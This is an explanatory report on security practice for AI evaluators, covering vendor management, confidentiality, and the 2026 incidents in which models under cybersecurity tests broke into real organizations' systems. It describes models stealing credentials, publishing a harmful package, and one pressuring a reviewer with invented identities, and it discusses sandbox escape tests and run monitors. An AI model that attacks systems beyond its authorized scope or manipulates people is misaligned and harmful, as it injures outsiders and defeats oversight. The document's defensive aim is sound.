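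The approved way of working should also be quick. An evaluator can offer researchers servers in its own cloud account, with logging, a tested login page and a spending alert already set up. If researchers can start a server in five minutes, they have little reason to rent one privately. Administrators can aim to answer requests for new tools the same day and record how long each answer takes. If the wait grows to a week, they should expect some researchers to use unapproved tools instead.

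Some researchers will already have unofficial servers. They are more likely to disclose them if administrators ask everyone at once and promise not to punish anyone for answering. METR had to revoke its researcher's access to contain the March theft, but colleagues could easily mistake this for punishment. Managers should explain why it was necessary and restore access as soon as it is safe. Otherwise, the next person who finds a problem on a private server may try to fix it alone.

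## Managing vendors and outside testing partners

An organization that manages all its own laptops can still keep most of its secrets on other companies' computers. Operations staff usually sign the contracts and pay the invoices, so they are among the first to know when an outsider is about to receive data or an account.

Vendors differ in what they can reach and how they are likely to fail.

| Vendor | Example | What it can reach | A typical failure |
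|---|---|---|---|
| Software service | Slack, which carries METR's internal chat | Whatever staff type or upload | Attackers break into the vendor, or a customer chooses the wrong sharing setting |
| Supplier of contract staff | An agency that provides programmers | Whatever the client's accounts allow | The worker is an impostor whom the agency never checked |
| Hosting provider | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | The machines that run the customer's own software | The customer leaves a database open to the internet |
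| Testing partner | Irregular, which tests AI models' hacking skills for developers | Unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards | A test affects real systems outside it |

An evaluator is also a vendor, because it supplies testing to the developers whose models it examines. METR is funded by donations, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all worked with it on risk assessments and provided access and free credits. METR's operations staff therefore have to answer the kind of security questions they ask their own suppliers. A developer can also be one of those suppliers. METR's 2025 audit lists OpenAI as a software vendor that supplies an AI tool.

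Testing partners also rely on vendors of their own. A developer that gives METR access to an unreleased model is trusting AWS too, because METR's testing platform runs there. If the developer's security team asks only about METR's staff and laptops, it will miss the companies that store the transcripts.

### The steps of vendor management

At the time of the audit, METR had a fairly standard vendor program that began with an inventory of critical vendors. An inventory is most useful on the day a vendor announces a breach. For example, METR used Hugging Face to get models and datasets, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. With a good inventory, an administrator can see within minutes what the organization kept with the vendor, which credentials to replace and who is responsible for the account. A list compiled from invoices will leave out free tools that researchers signed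 up for, so the administrator should also check which outside services staff log in to with their work accounts.

Due diligence means examining a vendor before signing anything. METR's policy covers cost, functions, risk, financial viability, compliance and performance. Financial viability matters for security because a failing company may lay off its security staff or sell its assets, including customers' data. How closely a vendor is examined should depend on what it will have access to. A caterer needs almost no examination, whereas a company that will hold transcripts from an unreleased model should explain who can read them and how it would detect a theft.

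METR signs a nondisclosure agreement with an outside party before sharing any information, and its written agreements with vendors include security commitments. An organization of about 30 people can't expect Amazon to rewrite its standard terms, but it can negotiate with a small consultancy. A contract mostly helps after something has gone wrong, by establishing who must pay or cooperate. To prevent a leak, the organization has to limit what the vendor can access. A consultant investigating one stolen key, for instance, needs the logs from the affected server but not the transcripts of every evaluation.

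METR reviews its critical vendors at least once a year, and its managers read AWS's own audit report annually. METR's auditors did not examine AWS and instead assumed that Amazon guards its data centers and destroys old disks properly. This is reasonable, since Amazon can't let every customer inspect its buildings, but a developer that relies on METR's audit also relies on an AWS audit it may never have read. Annual reviews are also too slow to catch recent changes to settings.

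Incident notice is the duty to tell a client about a breach that might affect them. After its API key was stolen in March 2026, METR alerted the AI company that had issued the key and kept the company informed during the investigation. A contract should set a deadline for the first notice and name the person who receives it. Otherwise the vendor may wait until it has a complete explanation, which can take weeks.

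The last step is ending the relationship. METR's controls require it to remove a departing customer's confidential data from its systems. When METR itself leaves a vendor, its staff need to export the data they want to keep and ask for written confirmation that the vendor has deleted the rest. They also need to close every account and revoke every key the vendor held, because accounts don't automatically close when a contract ends.

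### The Irregular incidents

Irregular builds simulated computer networks and tests AI models in them so that developers can learn how well an unreleased model hacks. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, where the model must break into a machine on the simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Because the model is told to attack, everyone outside the simulation relies on the limits around it for protection.

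After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026, Anthropic searched its own tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a Claude model broke into a real organization's systems. The six runs made up three incidents, all involving Irregular's test environment.

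Four of the runs attacked the same company, whose website happened to share a name with the fictional target. The model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, a model published a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the remaining run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real. Anthropic said the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

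Every prompt had told the model that it had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks real systems, which nobody notices until August |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents in Anthropic's first report |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins its review and stops all its cybersecurity evaluations |
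| July 24 | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and begins contacting the three affected organizations |
| July 29 | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses its three incidents |
| August 4 | OpenAI discloses its case |
| August 5 | Meta discloses its case |
| September 9 | Anthropic discloses the January incident |
| September 18 | News breaks that Google has confirmed its case |

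### Why both companies missed the open connection

Anthropic described the cause as both a "misunderstanding" with its partner and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. These are different failures. A misconfiguration is a departure from an agreed setup, so an engineer can find it by comparing the machine with the plan. The engineer can't make that comparison if the two companies never agreed on a plan.

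Some evidence suggests that the companies had not agreed on the test's setup. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that, according to a source, the test environment had internet access for realism, but the companies had not fully settled the procedures and safeguards. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular describes the access as unintentional, but also promises a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with customers to prevent "future misunderstandings." Under either account, each company could have assumed that the other had checked.

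Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular both missed chances to catch the problem. They could have tested every route to the internet beforehand, watched the runs as they happened, or read more of the transcripts and network logs afterwards. In August, Anthropic added that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It also conceded that its company-wide security effort that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

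Reading a sample of transcripts would probably not have revealed the problem. A reviewer who picked 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random and read them perfectly would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six (1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶). For an even chance, the reviewer would have had to read more than 15,000. Irregular makes a similar point, noting that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, in logs full of hacking by design. Checking the connection is far easier. An engineer who tried to open an outside website from the test machine could have found the fault in a minute, before any model used the connection.

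The shared name was a separate mistake. Irregular says it typically checks that a fictional company's name doesn't match a real one, but it missed this match because the real domain was not widely known. The testing partner could guard against this by registering the fictional company's web address itself, which usually costs very little. If someone else already owns the address, the registration will fail and staff will know to choose another name. This would not have prevented every attack, since Irregular reports that one model went to a site whose name was only similar.

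Anthropic came to assign the models more responsibility for the incidents. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the models to act as their developers intend. In September, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, dismissing evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It still believed the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. A better-behaved model might have stopped on its own, but the people who configure a test can't count on that.

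### Four developers, one vendor

Irregular served several competing developers, so the same fault affected all of them. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had broken into a real website that shared its name with a fictional target, and had found and used credentials to operate the site. Meta's disclosure came the next day, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular," according to a CNN report quoted by Willison (2026).

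Google's case became public last. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) reports that Irregular said all four companies' breaches were part of the same issue and that it had told the relevant developers in late July. Constantin argues that the shared issue makes this mainly a supplier management problem, since four companies independently losing control of their models would have been a different and more alarming event.

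The staggered disclosures made that hard for outsiders to see. Only Irregular could have known early on how many of its clients the fault had affected, and client confidentiality gave it a reason to stay silent. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that the firm declined in early August to say whether there were others. A contract could allow a vendor to tell all its clients about a shared fault immediately and to publish the number affected without naming them.

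Irregular later published its own account, which critics found lacking in detail. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that the account didn't give the total number of incidents, their dates, or the names of those responsible for the fixes. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected to Irregular's claim that the cases were "not materially separate," saying that a shared cause doesn't make several break-ins one incident. Woodward is right, because each organization that a model broke into has its own data to check and passwords to change.

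Those organizations had no contract with Irregular or with any developer. The two that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions. Vendor contracts usually cover how the vendor and client will notify each other, but for this kind of test they should also cover who will notify outsiders and how soon. Anthropic gave notice three days after identifying the incidents, over a weekend. That is fairly quick, although at least one intrusion was by then about three months old.

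Anthropic's first search also missed the January incident, which its staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

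### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a similar incident in the same month, but it had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 runs, a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

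In the most serious case, a model tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but said the margin had been narrow in several cases.

| | Irregular's tests for Anthropic | UK AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | On, though the model was told it was off | On, as intended |
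| Missing limit | No statement of which systems the model could attack | No instructions on how the model could use the internet |
| Discovery | Anthropic's review of old transcripts | Security monitoring of data leaving the test system |
| Time from first known action to discovery | About seven months for the oldest case | Three days |

UK AISI detected the activity on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour. It had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran, but a general security alarm happened to pick up the unusual traffic. UK AISI also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Approval for an exception should therefore expire when the model changes, just as a researcher's permission should expire when a project ends.

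A sealed network would also have prevented this incident, but it would have made the test less realistic. A compromise is to allow connections only to the few sites that hold the necessary tools. UK AISI already used detailed network controls of this kind in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its simulated networks.

UK AISI told OpenAI about the two GPT-5.6 Sol actions on August 3, six days after detecting the activity. It needed time to work out which models had done what, but it could have sent a two-line warning on the first day so that OpenAI could look for the same behavior in tests elsewhere. Partners should also keep their clients' tests separate, because in one of the two cases GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another company's model had left in public view.

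### Claude Mythos Preview and a contractor's environment

Vendors other than testing partners also have access to powerful models. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because of the model's hacking ability. The company gave 11 outside launch partners and around 40 other organizations access for defensive work. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorized users had been using the model since the day it was announced.

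Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments." According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the company also said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that environment.

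The rest comes from Bloomberg's reporting, which other outlets summarized. The group met in a private online chat and showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly used that person's access and an informed guess about the model's location online. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the guess drew on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group told Bloomberg it was curious and had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic's early statements neither confirmed nor denied the link to Mercor.

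If Bloomberg's account is correct, two vendors contributed to the leak, because information stolen from one helped outsiders use access through the other. Yet neither vendor alone may have seemed to hold anything that would give access to the model. Once thieves know a client's naming habits, the client can still make that knowledge useless by checking, at every request, whether the user has permission for that particular model. After a vendor breach, staff should also ask what the stolen information would help an attacker guess.

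David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies and that a leak "was bound to happen." If each of 50 organizations had a hypothetical 2% chance of leaking access, independent of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The reported leak came through a contractor rather than one of the announced partners, so a developer that counts only the partners on its public list will underestimate how many organizations can reach the model, and so the risk of a leak.

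### Who verifies what before a test starts

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models. It resumed them after setting out practices for every organization that tests such models with reduced safeguards against hacking. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally.

By default, a test must run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that connects only to the model's API. The API keys stay outside the sandbox, and the partner verifies the setup before every evaluation. Before the first run, the partner should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. The partner also confirms that the task has a solution, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around the rules. This happened in some UK AISI runs,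 where a faulty prompt led the model to treat going beyond the intended task as the only way to succeed.

Prompts must list the permitted targets and actions. Anthropic wants the limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," instead of claims like "You do not have internet access." If an engineer leaves internet access on by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the simulation. A monitor given these limits must watch each run and, if the model crosses them, end the run and alert a person.

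In August, OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing. The review would cover how OpenAI identifies risky evaluations, agrees on their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and when to stop a test, and clarify the procedures for reporting incidents.

Anthropic's practices leave most of the checking to the partner. But the Irregular incidents happened partly because two companies believed different things about the same machine, so someone at each company should confirm the most important facts. The checklist below combines Anthropic's practices with lessons from the other cases, and its division of work is a suggestion.

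| What must be true | Who checks it | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| A one-page sheet states whether internet access is on, which systems the model may attack and which safeguards are off | The partner's test lead writes it | The developer's evaluation lead signs it |
| The test machine can reach only the approved addresses | The partner's engineer tries to connect to others on the day | The developer checks that a web page it set up for this purpose received no visit |
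| Fictional names and web addresses belong to nobody else | The partner's operations staff search for them and register the addresses | A colleague repeats the search before each new round of tests |
| The model can't easily escape the sandbox | The partner has the model try, under supervision | The developer reads the results |
| The task has a solution within the rules | The partner's engineer solves it | Someone who didn't design it reviews the solution |
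| The prompt matches the sheet | The partner's test lead compares them | The developer's evaluation lead does the same |
| API keys are outside the sandbox and will expire | The partner's IT administrator | The developer's administrator, who can see the expiry date |
| The monitor can stop a run | The partner's engineer triggers it with a harmless violation | The person on call reports receiving the alert |
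| Only approved people can use the model | The partner's operations staff list them | The developer's administrator compares the list with the accounts |
| Someone at each company will answer an urgent call and knows who would notify outsiders | Operations staff exchange numbers | Each calls the other's number |

Loading the developer's web page is an easy test because the developer doesn't need access to the partner's systems. If the test machine can load the page, the developer's log will record the visit. An empty log is weaker evidence because a model might find a route that the engineer didn't try. The partner should therefore test several kinds of connection.

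A checklist becomes a control point only if somebody can refuse to go ahead when an item is blank. The simplest way to arrange this is for the developer's administrator to activate the API key only after receiving the completed checklist. If the partner later changes the environment, the administrator should suspend the key until both companies have repeated the affected checks.

These checks take time that evaluators often lack. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours for its tests. Four hours of checking would take 6% to 8% of that, which is tolerable, but a serious attempt to break out of the sandbox could take days. The partner can make that attempt when it builds the environment and repeat only the quick checks before each run. A developer that sends a model two days before its release deadline makes its partner more likely to skip something.

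### The burden on small evaluators

Heavy security requirements could exclude small independent evaluators. After its two security incidents, METR hired a security lead, bought more help from its security consultant, Calif, and planned to hire a full-time security engineer. Two such employees would be about 7% of a staff of 30, but 40% of a staff of five. A university group with a good idea for a new test might give up, leaving the work to a few large firms and government institutes.

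A smaller field would be bad for security as well as research. A single faulty environment affected four developers because they all used the same vendor. If strict rules drove out Irregular's competitors, the next such mistake could affect even more of the industry. A developer that wanted to avoid a critical evaluator could also misuse the rules by repeatedly finding fault with the evaluator's security, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the concerns were sincere.

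A badly contained test mainly harms strangers who never agreed to take part. A hospital or software company should not have to accept a greater chance of a break-in because an evaluator has a small budget. Large budgets and specialist staff are not enough to make a test safe either, since the faults occurred at a security company and a government institute. Developers should therefore judge a partner by whether the particular test is safe, which a small group can sometimes show as well as a large one.

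Matching the requirements to the type of access removes much of the burden. Anthropic's practices apply in full only to partners that run cybersecurity tests in their own environments or with their own agents, and customers using models with normal safeguards are exempt. A five-person group studying whether a public model flatters its users, for example, doesn't need a hardened sandbox.

For riskier tests, a developer or government institute could lend small evaluators an environment that it has already checked. The evaluator would supply the tasks and read the results, while the host would maintain the network and the monitoring. However, a developer hosting the test could see what the evaluator was looking for and might adjust the model or prepare a reply, so a government institute or a nonprofit shared by several evaluators would be a better host. Evaluators should still run their own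 connection test, because a fault in a shared environment could affect everyone who uses it.

Developers could reduce the paperwork by accepting a common set of questions. METR has worked with five developers. If each sent its own annual security questionnaire, and a questionnaire took 40 hours to answer, METR would spend 200 hours a year, or five working weeks, answering them. One shared questionnaire with a few additions for each developer might take 60 hours. Publishing the requirements would also make it harder for a developer to invent new ones for an evaluator it disliked.

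Developers can most easily afford to pay for their evaluators' security, but an evaluator that depends on a developer for its security lead's salary may hesitate to criticize that developer. Foundations and governments could instead offer grants earmarked for security staff shared by several small evaluators. Until such funding exists, a small evaluator without a secure environment should decline to test unreleased models with reduced safeguards, unless someone else can host the models safely.

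## Protecting unpublished results without silencing safety concerns

An evaluator's staff often know which developer has sent them a model and how well the model did in recent tests. Much of this information will be public within months, but the evaluator has promised to keep it secret until then. Most people who might disclose it early mean no harm.

### How results leak without a break-in

An office can expose confidential information even when no one shares it deliberately. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that it works out of Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some AI company staff. If the display outside a meeting room there reads "pre-release results" beside a developer's name, a rival's employee walking past learns that a new model exists and can guess that it will launch soon. If the walls are thin, the employee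 could also overhear the results. A bland calendar title and a soundproofed room prevent both leaks.

Truthful denials leak information too. Suppose a listener knows that one of four developers has just sent an evaluator a model. An employee who truthfully says "not that one" about the first developer raises the listener's chance of guessing correctly from one in four to one in three. After three denials, the listener knows which developer sent the model. To reveal nothing, the employee must give the same reply about all four, which is why METR counts confirming a lack of access as a slip.

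Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, raise the same problem. If an evaluator's employee publicly puts the chance of a model's release this month at 95%, readers who know where the employee works may copy the forecast. Avoiding only the questions on which they have inside knowledge would also reveal information, since readers could notice an active forecaster's sudden silence. Staying out of whole subjects, such as release dates, is simpler.

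Restricted material can leak when people copy it into other documents, as when a researcher pastes a chart into a slide deck that everyone can open. Operations staff can also expose an evaluator's link to a developer through travel bookings, invoices or the file names of confidentiality agreements. METR's confidentiality policy accordingly covers funding and relationships with developers as well as test results.

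### METR's levels, codenames and copies of code

METR assigns information to one of six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within the organization. At the restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know a private model's abilities, evaluation schedule and developer. More of METR's staff can see its own methods, tasks and infrastructure, and it eventually publishes much of that work. The level appears as a prefix on chat channels, documents and other material, so readers can see how to treat it without remembering the policy.

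Staff refer to an unreleased model by its codename and to its developer as, for example, the "playful-panda lab." Using the codename in every conversation builds a habit that staff keep when others can overhear them. The protection is modest, because a stranger who hears that the playful-panda lab has postponed its launch may identify the lab from next week's news.

METR's agents are public, and its core team can read the code that analyzes results, but METR also creates a secret fork for each evaluation, a separate copy of the code that only the people working on that evaluation can open. It does this because code written to test a private model can easily reveal the model's settings or unusual features. The forks create extra work, since engineers who fix a bug in the main version must also fix it in every copy.

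METR manages membership of restricted channels centrally, so researchers can't decide who joins. It also logs the lapses that these limits don't prevent.

METR hasn't published who maintains each of these measures. The division of work below is a suggestion.

| Measure | Upkeep | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Level prefixes | Change the prefix when a model becomes public or a finding becomes more sensitive | Operations staff, when the project lead tells them |
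| Codenames | Choose each name at random and guard the list that links names to developers | One member of the operations staff and a deputy |
| Copies of code | Create a copy at the start and close it at the end | Engineers |
| Channel membership | Add and remove people as the team changes | IT administrator |
| Slip log | Record each slip, arrange a review and check that somebody made the agreed change | Operations staff |

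Access to a project's channels, code and model should be based on a single list of team members, kept by the project lead. If each has its own list, a researcher who leaves the project may lose access to the model but remain in the channel where colleagues discuss it.

Operations staff also need to lower documents' levels promptly. If hundreds of documents still carry the highest prefix a year after the model's release, staff will learn that the prefix often means nothing.

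### METR's May 2026 incident

In early May 2026, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. METR reported that the hackers tried stolen passwords, sent deceptive messages, and tried to obtain OAuth tokens, which let one program act on a user's behalf in another.

Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a query tool through its public online viewer for published transcripts. The tool accepted database queries in SQL and could not change any data. By default it searched only published material, but a bug let users reach unpublished results as well.

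That database was supposed to hold nothing from sensitive models, but a filing mistake had put some of their transcripts in it. Without that mistake, an attacker who found the bug could still have read some unpublished results about public models, which METR would have regretted but could have tolerated.

After the tip, METR turned off nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out the scope of the attack. The shutdown took the faulty query tool offline, but METR restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher then found the bug and reported it privately. METR took the tool down again and paid the researcher a bounty.

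The attackers had tried the tool in passing before METR learned of the campaign, and they did not return to it. To read the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to find the bug, work out which records mattered and download them without causing an error message. METR considers this highly unlikely. That conclusion depends on how complete its logs were, and it has since expanded its logging of database queries.

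METR separated its public applications from its internal systems, shut down old infrastructure it no longer needed, and paid Calif, its security consultant, to carry out further test attacks. The brief return of the faulty tool suggests that restoring a service after an emergency should also require the same review as launching a new one, because the people restoring it are tired and eager to get back to work.

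Even if each sensitive transcript had carried the right prefix, the query tool would still have returned it. People use a prefix to decide how to treat a document, but the tool applied the database's rules, which treated every transcript alike.

A team that files 99.9% of its transcripts correctly will still misplace ten in every 10,000, and one may be enough to break a promise to a developer. Software can instead attach the sensitivity level when a model produces the transcript, since the relay that passed on the question can identify which model answered it. The less sensitive database can then reject any transcript marked as sensitive. As a further check, an administrator can search that database every night for the codenames and technical identifiers of private models, so that staff can move any misplaced transcripts before an outsider finds them.

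### The OpenAI dismissals

Rules that hide a release date from competitors can also hide a serious problem from people who could act on it. Suppose one member of a five-person evaluation team thinks a model has learned to evade its developer's monitoring, but the team lead considers the evidence too weak to mention. An information barrier prevents that member from asking a colleague outside the team for a second opinion. Going to a journalist would break the confidentiality agreement and might reveal the evasion method to people who would use it.

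A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell a breach of confidentiality from a safety disclosure. In the autumn of 2026, the company dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation after its models broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

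CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that OpenAI first publicly said the three researchers had handled sensitive information outside company procedures. OpenAI also said it had found a pattern of misconduct. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company later called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI did not publish the specific violations.

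The three researchers replied in a four-page letter on October 8. They denied giving the technology news site The Information the concerns it published about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They also denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and said the dismissals had left colleagues afraid to speak up.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, but not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Fortune.

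What Korbak told METR and which rule OpenAI thinks he broke are not public. METR had published its report on the Hugging Face incident at the end of August, after two of its employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In that report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reposted by beSpacific, METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. The report gives no sign that OpenAI obstructed the investigation, but it can't show whether Korbak followed the company's rules during it.

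Balesni's case may depend on who had to approve what he shared. According to the letter, his work was "cross-company" and concerned commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. That would protect secrets if he correctly judged which details were sensitive. A company could still require someone else to check, since the person who wrote a document may not know which harmless-looking line would help a competitor.

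Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT never did. If she is right, IT's failure to remove her access later became a reason to dismiss her.

The request to IT to remove access and the log showing when the employee last opened the mailbox could settle much of this. The dates matter because leaving a permission in place does not justify using it for another purpose. Employees should make such requests through a system that records them, and IT should confirm in writing when it has removed the access, so that the record protects both the employee and the employer.

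Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a real rule because they thought safety required it, or managers may have enforced the rule more strictly because the conversations were unwelcome. Outsiders can't judge without the evidence. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR. Instead, the company announced further METR assessments in November, although critics thought the new arrangements gave assessors too little access.

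A written agreement on what a contact may share would prevent some disputes of this kind. For each outside investigation, the developer can list the topics its contact may discuss freely and those that need approval, and name a person who must answer approval requests within a day. If the developer later alleges a breach, both sides can refer to the list.

### What embedded evaluators may publish

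Evaluators who work inside a developer can also alert the public by publishing. The usual terms have improved over the past year. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, an assessor needed written approval before publishing its work. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract. The excerpts allow disclosures that a law or court requires, but contain no exception for an assessor who voluntarily reports a danger. OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

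The newer arrangements mostly replace approval with redaction. The developer removes certain material, and the evaluator publishes the rest. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto what its six METR visitors publish. At OpenAI, Transluce has editorial control over its report but must show it to the company before publishing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a four-month project at OpenAI with a team of six, and stressed Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's more detailed terms.

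| | METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer may have removed | Any non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable |
| Further restriction | None stated in METR's redaction summary | No results about models used only inside OpenAI | Nothing based on talks with employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
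| What the evaluator may say about the limits | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused | How redactions affected its conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm something |

The right to describe what is missing is important because it lets readers see roughly how much they are taking on trust. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk from the Anthropic assessment, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. However, it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the secret.

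The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models leaves a larger gap. A developer may use a powerful model for months without releasing it, and the public would learn nothing about it from Transluce's report. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce must first raise any dispute with its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate to OpenAI's executives and the committee, and if that is not enough, raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee might act on a danger that Transluce can't publish, though the committee is still part of the organization that Transluce is assessing.

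Apollo's rule about conversations sensibly gives the company a chance to correct errors, since an employee may be mistaken or repeat gossip. But it also means that an employee who tells an evaluator about a hidden problem relies partly on OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so, but with a team of six speaking to perhaps a dozen researchers, that statement could help managers guess who talked. Apollo can protect the employee by looking for documents that prove the same point.

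### California's SB 53

SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers (the companies that train the largest models) from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers from advanced AI, or from using contracts to silence them. The protected employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has authority to investigate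 or correct the problem.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway.

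These protections leave out many of the people who might notice a problem. A METR employee working in Anthropic's office is not Anthropic's employee, and METR is not a frontier developer. An IT administrator at a developer may discover that somebody has turned off a monitoring system, but probably isn't responsible for managing AI risk. The law's list of recipients doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators. If OpenAI did dismiss Korbak over his conversations with METR, SB 53 might not help him unless he had also raised a qualifying concern with someone on the list.

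Other laws fill part of the gap. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected illegal conduct. Federal law protects anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Neither helps much when a company is doing something dangerous but legal, which is quite possible in a field with so few rules.

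### Need-to-know rules and hidden problems

Supporters of strict need-to-know rules can point out that without them, developers would show evaluators much less. Secrecy can also protect the public directly when a finding reveals how to cause harm, and some facts are too dangerous to publish at all.

A dispute over Anthropic's research speed supports this argument. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In a private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR could make this criticism because Anthropic had trusted it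 with the private report.

The same episode also supports the critics. The public statement was accurate but misleading, and readers could not tell until METR described the private version. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of AI escaping human control is too immature for outsiders to rely on an evaluator's private judgment. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk, so other researchers need to see the evidence and debate how to interpret it. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. The argument is persuasive for evidence about how models behave, but less so for training details that would mainly help competitors.

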